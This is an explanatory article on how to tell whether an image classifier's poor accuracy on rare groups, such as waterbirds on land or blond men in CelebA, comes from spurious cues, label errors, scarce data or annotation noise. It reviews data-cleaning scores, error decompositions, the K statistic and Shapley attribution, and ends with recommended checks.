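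In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) try to separate mislabelled images from rare and complex ones. They split the training set into two halves, train a network on one half until it classifies every image correctly, and then continue training it on the other half alone. They score each image from the first half by the epoch during this second stage after which the network no longer classifies it correctly.

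Mislabelled images should be forgotten quickly, because the second half contains many similar pictures with the right label. Rare images should be forgotten more slowly, because the second half contains few similar pictures with a different label. In the experiments, networks did forget mislabelled images quickly and rare ones slowly, and they kept classifying complex ones correctly.

On CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small pictures, with 10% of the labels wrong, the score separated mislabelled images from correctly labelled ones with an AUC of 0.94. The epoch at which the network learned an image for good gave an AUC of 0.74, but average confidence during ordinary training did slightly better than the score, with 0.95.

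But the method treats images that conflict with a cue much like mislabelled ones. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from aeroplanes, horses against blue backgrounds and planes against green ones were among the first images it forgot. The accompanying theory suggests this happens because such images break its assumption that a rare group shares no features with the common ones. When that assumption holds, training on common images barely affects the rare group. A waterbird on land, however, shares its forest background with thousands of landbirds, so further training on those would push the network towards labelling it "landbird". Maini and colleagues sensibly use early forgetting to discover spurious cues, but someone who deleted the early-forgotten images as mislabelled would also remove correctly labelled ones.

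### What automatic cleaning could delete

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) shows how severe this could be on Waterbirds. It scores each training image by how fragile a fully trained network's classification of that image is under perturbation. The score flagged 462 images, including 70.7% of the landbirds on water and 69.6% of the waterbirds on land. Only 36.6% of the flagged images belonged to a minority group because the majority groups are so large.

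The score is meant to find minority images, and it does so quite well. If someone mistook the flagged images for label errors and deleted them, 17 waterbirds on land and 54 landbirds on water would remain. The background would then match the class in 98.4% of the training images instead of 95%, which would make the classifier even more likely to rely on it.

The deletion would also leave many of the real errors in place. Around 70 of the 1,057 training images labelled as waterbirds on water probably show landbirds, but the score flagged only about 37 images in that group. Even if all 37 were mislabelled, it would have missed almost half of the errors.

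Average accuracy is a poor check on this kind of cleaning. Maini and colleagues judged deletions by accuracy on the whole test set, which improved when they removed quickly forgotten images from data with noisy labels. On a dataset like Waterbirds, that average could rise even if accuracy on the worst group fell sharply.

Few developers of these scores had measured how well they work on different kinds of hard image. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) divides hard images into mislabelled ones, outliers that do not belong in the data, and atypical ones that are rare but valid. The paper reviews how 18 scoring methods were originally tested. Five were tested quantitatively on uniformly random label errors, and none on atypical images. The paper also tests 13 methods on eight kinds of hardness and finds that performance varies between kinds. It notes that outliers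 may be worth removing, whereas atypical images may be a reason to collect more. Waterbirds on land are atypical in this sense, but the three categories do not distinguish images that are merely rare from those that also conflict with a cue.

Trusted examples make it easier to separate mislabelled images from correctly labelled ones. If a landbird in a forest is mislabelled "waterbird", POTER, the method in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, gives it a low weight because it looks unlike the trusted waterbirds in forests. A genuine waterbird in a forest usually gets a high weight. On the original Waterbirds labels, waterbirds on land received about ten times the average weight, but the weights varied widely, and a quarter of the 56 images in this group received less than 0.91 times the average. Some of these may be mislabelled landbirds,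 but only about four of the 56 should be, so the method probably also gives low weights to several correctly labelled waterbirds that merely look unusual.

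## How to separate the causes

Checking the labels, retraining the model or editing the cue should give different results depending on what caused a group's low score. The table lists the expected results for a rare group, such as blond men, assuming that a single cause produced the whole failure.

| Cause | Blind relabelling | Confidence interval | More rare training images | Balanced control model | Cue swap |
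|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious cue | People confirm the labels | Gap exceeds the margin | Score rises | Score rises | Many predictions change |
| Too few training examples | People confirm the labels | Gap exceeds the margin | Score rises | Score stays low | Few predictions change |
| Label error | People agree on a different label | Gap exceeds the margin | Little change | Score stays low | Few predictions change |
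| Annotation ambiguity | People disagree with each other | Gap exceeds the margin | Little change | Score stays low | Few predictions change |
| Intrinsic difficulty | People are slow or cannot tell | Gap exceeds the margin | Little change | Score stays low | Few predictions change |
| Too few test images | People confirm the labels | Gap lies within the margin | No consistent change | No consistent change | Few predictions change |

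In blind relabelling, new annotators don't see the recorded label or the model's answer, and ideally don't see the second attribute either. The control model here is trained on data with some common images removed and the number of rare ones unchanged.

The predictions for retraining concern the rare group's score because a gap between groups can close without the classifier improving. For example, a classifier that labels everyone blond has no accuracy gap between blond men and blond women. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, trained CelebA classifiers with a penalty for unequal accuracy. A stronger penalty made accuracy more equal across groups but lowered it for every group, including the worst-performing one.

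No single test reliably separates reliance on a cue from a shortage of examples, because a shortage can cause the reliance. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) simulates this with tissue images from several hospitals. The rare class had 100 images, and the hospital was correlated with the class. When the common class also had 100 images, the network learned weak features and relied partly on the hospital. Average accuracy across the groups rose with moderately more images of the common class, but dropped with thirty times as many. A cue swap on the network trained with two equally small classes would have shown that it relied on the hospital, but not that a lack of data had contributed to this. Testing for that requires enlarging all the groups in proportion and repeating the swap.

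Annotation ambiguity and intrinsic difficulty are also hard to separate, because annotators disagree both when hair is dark blond and when the light is too dim to see its colour well. Relabelling can separate the two causes only if annotators have a second photograph of the same person in better light.

### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the gap between two groups' error rates into three terms. Their result covers false-negative rates, so it applies to the comparison between blond men and blond women. The definitions involve an imagined experiment:

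1. Train the same kind of network many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size from the same source. For an image $x$, the main prediction $\tilde{y}(x)$ is the answer that most of these networks give.
2. Let the optimal prediction $y^*(x)$ be the label most likely to be recorded for an image with this content.
3. The bias $B(x)$ is 1 if the main prediction differs from the optimal one, and 0 otherwise.
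4. The variance $V(x)$ is the share of networks whose answer differs from the main prediction.
5. The noise $N(x)$ is the probability that the recorded label differs from the optimal prediction.

The expected error on the image is then

$$\text{error}(x) = c_n(x)\,N(x) + B(x) + c_v(x)\,V(x).$$

The factor $c_v$ is 1 if the main prediction is optimal and −1 if it is not. With $q$ for the share of networks that give the optimal answer, $c_n = 2q - 1$. Averaging each term over a group gives $\bar N$, $\bar B$ and $\bar V$, and the gap between groups 0 and 1 is

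$$\big|(\bar N_0 - \bar N_1) + (\bar B_0 - \bar B_1) + (\bar V_0 - \bar V_1)\big|.$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that "blond" is the optimal answer for a photograph, that annotators record it 90% of the time, and that only 30% of the networks give it. Then $N = 0.1$, $B = 1$, $V = 0.3$, $c_v = -1$ and $c_n = -0.4$, so the expected error is $-0.04 + 1 - 0.3 = 0.66$. Noise lowers the error here because a wrong answer sometimes matches a wrong label. If 95% of the networks gave the optimal answer, the same noise would raise the error by 9 percentage points.

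Variance is the easiest term to estimate, by training several networks on resampled versions of the training set and counting how often individual networks disagree with the majority prediction. Noise is harder to estimate. Chen and colleagues list methods that compare each case with its nearest neighbours or use an ensemble of classifiers, but none is guaranteed to approach the true value without assumptions about the data. In their study of income prediction, the nearest-neighbour method gave an estimated unavoidable error of 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women.

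Comparing a photograph's label with those of its nearest neighbours could be misleading if the measure of similarity depends on the background. The nearest neighbours of a gull in a forest would then be mostly landbirds, and the method would flag the gull's correct label as noise. Having several people label each image is a more direct way to find wrong labels.

Bias is the error left after subtracting noise and variance, so it can't be identified unless the noise is known, negligible or equal in both groups. Comparing two models, as Chen and colleagues suggest, cancels the noise only approximately unless it is small. They reason that noise does not depend on the model, but the noise term in their formula for classification errors contains $c_n$, which does.

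They also fit a learning curve to each group $g$:

$$\text{error}_g(n) = \alpha_g\, n^{-\beta_g} + \delta_g.$$

The first term shrinks as the number of training examples $n$ grows, while $\delta_g$ contains the noise and the bias that more data of the same kind would not remove. On the income data, the gap in false-negative rates fell by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. For cancer patients in a study of hospital deaths, the curves suggested that more training examples would not help, so Chen and colleagues recommended collecting more information about each patient, such as laboratory results.

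The curve would be hard to fit for Waterbirds, because an eighth of the training set contains only seven waterbirds on land. Chen and colleagues had trouble estimating $\delta_g$ even in a simple simulation.

Reliance on a cue mostly adds bias. For example, if nearly all networks trained on fresh samples with the same 95/5 split call a particular gull in a forest a landbird, the main prediction for that picture is wrong. A shortage of examples mainly adds variance, because each network memorises different details and fails on different new birds. Ambiguous annotations, random label errors and pictures that show too little of the core feature for anyone to judge count as noise. Pictures that show enough of the core feature but are hard for the network to learn from add bias or variance.

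The decomposition can't detect systematic label errors, so it can't replace checking the labels. If the dataset always labels a Western Meadowlark "waterbird", the optimal prediction by this definition is also "waterbird", and a network that correctly answers "landbird" counts as biased.

Zietlow and colleagues apply the same decomposition to image classifiers and conclude that nearly all of the gap is variance. They argue that the measured noise is zero because datasets such as CelebA record one label per image, and that the bias is close to zero because large networks fit the training images almost perfectly.

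The claim about noise is correct only as a description of the dataset, since one label per image hides any disagreement between annotators. The claim about bias doesn't follow if the model relies on a cue, because a network can fit every training image and still misclassify the same new gulls after every retraining. To check, one could train ten networks on different random halves of Waterbirds and attribute the test errors they share to bias and the rest to variance.

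### The statistic K

The measure of added difficulty that Bell and colleagues propose, which they call K, is more specific to spurious correlations. It compares a network trained in the standard way with one trained on images weighted by

$$w_i = \frac{N}{N_{a_i, y_i}},$$

where $N$ is the number of training images and $N_{a_i,y_i}$ is the size of the image's group. In CelebA, a blond man gets about 52 times the weight of a non-blond woman. K compares the probabilities that the two networks give to the correct labels of the worst test group:

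$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}.$$

A high K means that the worst group's labels are much more probable under the reweighted network. Measures that use only the group counts, such as mutual information, can't replace K because they don't account for whether a network can learn the cue. For example, colour may predict the label in Coloured MNIST, but a network that receives grey images can't use it.

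Bell and colleagues do not say whether the likelihood is for the whole group or an average per image. An average seems more likely, because a total ratio of $e^{2.39} \approx 11$ over 180 blond men would be a ratio of only 1.013 per man, too small to explain the improvement that reweighting usually brings. The last column of the table assumes an average per image.

| Dataset | K | Standard deviation of group accuracies | Likelihood ratio per image |
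|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 points | 10.9 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 points | 3.7 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 points | 1.2 |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.1 points | 0.6 |

The MetaShift task here is to tell cats from dogs in indoor and outdoor scenes. Each NICO++ group pairs an object with a context such as grass, rock or dim light. Under standard training, group accuracies vary almost as much on NICO++ as on Waterbirds, but reweighting lowered the probability the model gave to the worst group's labels on NICO++. The correlation between class and context therefore explains little of the gaps on NICO++, and the same seems true of MetaShift.

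A control dataset built by Bell and colleagues supports this reading. The task was to separate animals from plants, and the second attribute was whether the photograph came from Asia or Europe. A simple classifier could not identify the continent better than chance, so the task had no practical spurious cue. K was 0.22, slightly above the value for MetaShift, and the group accuracies still had a standard deviation of 6.5 points. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* similarly argues that many popular tests of performance on new kinds of data do not contain the harmful shifts in spurious correlations that they are supposed to test.

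K requires good group labels. When Bell and colleagues randomly changed some background labels in Waterbirds, K became worse at detecting the correlation. Automatic labelling is not yet a dependable substitute, since Delzer and Bender found that a group-discovery tool performed poorly on complex features and very small groups. Even accurate labels cover only the recorded attribute. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* reports that the groups in standard benchmarks do not fully capture the spurious correlations present, so a low K for one attribute does not rule out reliance on another.

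Reweighting by group also balances the classes. In experiments by Idrissi and colleagues on CelebA, weighting only the classes equally gave about 70% of the gain from weighting the groups equally. On Waterbirds, it gave under 30%. These shares are very rough because the gains are small compared with the variation between runs.

If balancing the classes only changes the prior odds, it adds a constant to the log-odds of the rarer class. This constant is 1.74 for CelebA and 1.20 for Waterbirds, and it is the most that the log-likelihood of an image in that class can rise. Class balance could then explain at most 1.74 of the 2.39 for CelebA and 1.20 of the 1.32 for Waterbirds, again assuming averages per image.

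For Waterbirds, the true contribution is probably much smaller. The animal and plant dataset has the same group sizes, so reweighting changes its class balance just as much, but its K is only 0.22. Animals and plants may be easier to separate than birds, which would leave less room for improvement, but most of the Waterbirds value still seems to come from the background. CelebA has no such comparison. Dividing the reweighted network's likelihood by that of a class-balanced network, instead of the standard one, would remove much of the problem.

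K can also be low when both networks rely completely on the spurious cue. If every training waterbird were on water and every landbird on land, there would be no exceptions to give more weight to, so both networks would rely on the background and K would be near zero. K could also be near zero if both networks memorised the exceptions, as in the first CelebA experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, where Group DRO did no better than standard training. Bell and colleagues found that different learning rates and batch sizes gave highly correlated sets of K values, which suggests that the ranking of datasets is stable, though the values could still shift.

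### A worked case with invented numbers

Suppose a standard model classifies 85 of the 180 blond men in CelebA's test set as blond, an accuracy of 47.2%. The group size is real and the accuracy matches a published result, but the other numbers in this example are invented.

Five annotators judge the hair in each photograph with the face hidden. They agree that 136 of the men are blond and that 24 are not, and they are split on the other 20. The standard model had labeled 78 of the 136 blond men correctly, an accuracy of 57.4%. It had also labeled as blond 2 of the 24 men who are not and 5 of the 20 disputed cases.

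A control model trained on equal numbers of images from all four groups classifies 124 of the confirmed cases, 17 of the rejected ones and 17 of the disputed ones as blond.

| Model | All 180 photographs, original labels | The 136 confirmed blond men |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.2% | 57.4% |
| Control | 87.8% | 91.2% |

Correcting both the labels and the training data raises accuracy by 44 points, but the share due to the labels depends on which is corrected first. Correcting the labels first adds 10.1 points, and switching to the control model then adds the other 33.8. Switching to the control model first adds 40.6 points, which leaves only 3.4 for the labels. The old labels lower the control model's score less because it calls more people blond, including many whom the new annotators rejected.

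The control model doesn't show what the standard model responded to, so the researchers edit the 136 confirmed photographs to make each face look female without changing the hair. As a placebo, they redraw each face as male. The standard model gets 80 photographs right with the male faces and 96 with the female faces, a difference of 11.8 percentage points, plus or minus about 6. Between the two versions, 18 answers change from wrong to right and 2 from right to wrong.

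Changing apparent sex recovers about 12 of the 34 points that separate the two models on the confirmed photographs. Removing the cue might recover fewer, because the edit replaces a misleading cue with a helpful one. The remaining 22 points could come from class balance, or from features correlated with sex that the edit didn't change, such as hair length.

### Why the shares depend on the order

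Causes interact because a classifier turns a continuous score into a yes-or-no answer. Suppose the evidence from the hair adds some amount to the log-odds of "blond", the rarity of blond people in training subtracts 1.7, and a male face subtracts 1.5. The model predicts "blond" if the total is positive. The table shows the totals for three men.

| Evidence from the hair | No correction | Classes balanced | Sex cue removed | Both corrections |
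|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | +0.8 | +2.5 | +2.3 | +4.0 |
| 2.5 | −0.7 | +1.0 | +0.8 | +2.5 |
| 1.0 | −2.2 | −0.5 | −0.7 | +1.0 |

Either correction alone is enough for the man with 2.5, so all the credit goes to the one applied first. The man with 1.0 needs both, so the credit goes to the one applied last. If the group contains many men like the one with 2.5, whichever correction is applied first will look more important.

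The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages a cause's contribution over all possible orders. With $v(S)$ for the score after correcting the causes in $S$, the share of cause $a$ when there is one other cause $b$ is

$$\phi_a = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(a) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(a,b) - v(b)\big].$$

*A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) works out a similar case by averaging a cause's effect before and after another part of the system changes. In the hair example, this average assigns 6.8 of the full 44 points to the labels and 37.2 to the control model. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses the method to attribute a change in performance to several shifts in the data. It proves that the shares always add up to the total and that a shift with no effect on performance gets zero. *Explaining medical AI performance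 disparities across sites with confounder Shapley value analysis* (2021) applies the method to differences in patients and clinical standards between hospitals.

Averaging is a convention, and it hides the interaction. Relabelling gives an improvement of 10.1 points with the standard model and 3.4 with the control, so the average of 6.8 points attributed to the labels predicts neither result. Reporting both figures is more informative.

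The share of the gap assigned to each cause also depends on which causes someone lists. *Who's responsible?* (2019) examined a face classifier that was 22.9 points more accurate on white men than on black women. It attributed 22.1 of those points to the learning algorithm and the rest to the training data. "The algorithm" could include reliance on a cue, a bad threshold or poor features, so the result gives little guidance on what to repair.

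A better list of causes for comparing men with women would separate differences in the pictures from differences in how they are labeled. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) distinguishes shifts in the inputs from shifts in how outcomes depend on those inputs. The inputs differ if blond men tend to have shorter hair than blond women, while the way labels depend on the inputs differs if annotators call the same shade blond on a man and brown on a woman.

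Measuring the interactions between labels, class balance and the sex cue requires four models, each scored under both the old and the new labels. The least familiar of the four would be trained on data in which sex does not predict hair color but blond people still make up 15% of the images. CelebA has enough images for such a training set, with 1,387 blond men, 1,387 blond women, and about 7,900 non-blond people of each sex. Comparing this model with the fully balanced one would give a fairly clean estimate of the effect of class balance.

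### What to report before blaming a cue

Four checks seem to be the minimum. The time estimates assume five seconds per label and thirty seconds per audited edit.

1. **Report accuracy on every group, with margins and several training runs.** This costs little beyond the extra runs. The report should also state how the researchers chose the settings. When Idrissi and colleagues chose them by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, standard training lost 15.6 points on the worst group, averaged over four datasets. The control model needs the same selection rule and a comparable search.
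2. **Relabel the worst group and the other group in the same class.** For CelebA, five people could label the 180 blond men and 180 of the blond women in two and a half hours of total work. For Waterbirds, someone can first check the 200 species names against the published definition.
3. **Train a control model with the cue made uninformative, and another with only the classes balanced.** Discarding images makes this cheap. Idrissi and colleagues report a typical time of 5 minutes per epoch for training on group-balanced subsets, 19 for class-balanced subsets and 39 for standard training.
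4. **Swap the cue, include a placebo, and audit the edits.** Waterbirds comes with outlines of the birds, so a short script can replace the backgrounds. Faces are much more expensive, because a generative editor has to redraw them and someone has to check that the hair stayed the same.

The audit in the last step can be small. If someone checks 60 randomly chosen edits and finds no change to the core feature, the true rate of bad edits is below 5% with 95% confidence. Alavi corrects for the remaining errors by dividing the share of changed predictions by one minus the upper limit on that rate. With a 5% limit, a measured 12% would become at most 12.6%, apart from sampling error in the 12%.

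Relabelling should come first, because it takes little work and can change which images the other tests need to explain. If the cue can't be edited reliably, as is still true of apparent sex in CelebA, a paper can report that the failure decreases when sex no longer predicts the label, but it should not claim that the model relies on sex.
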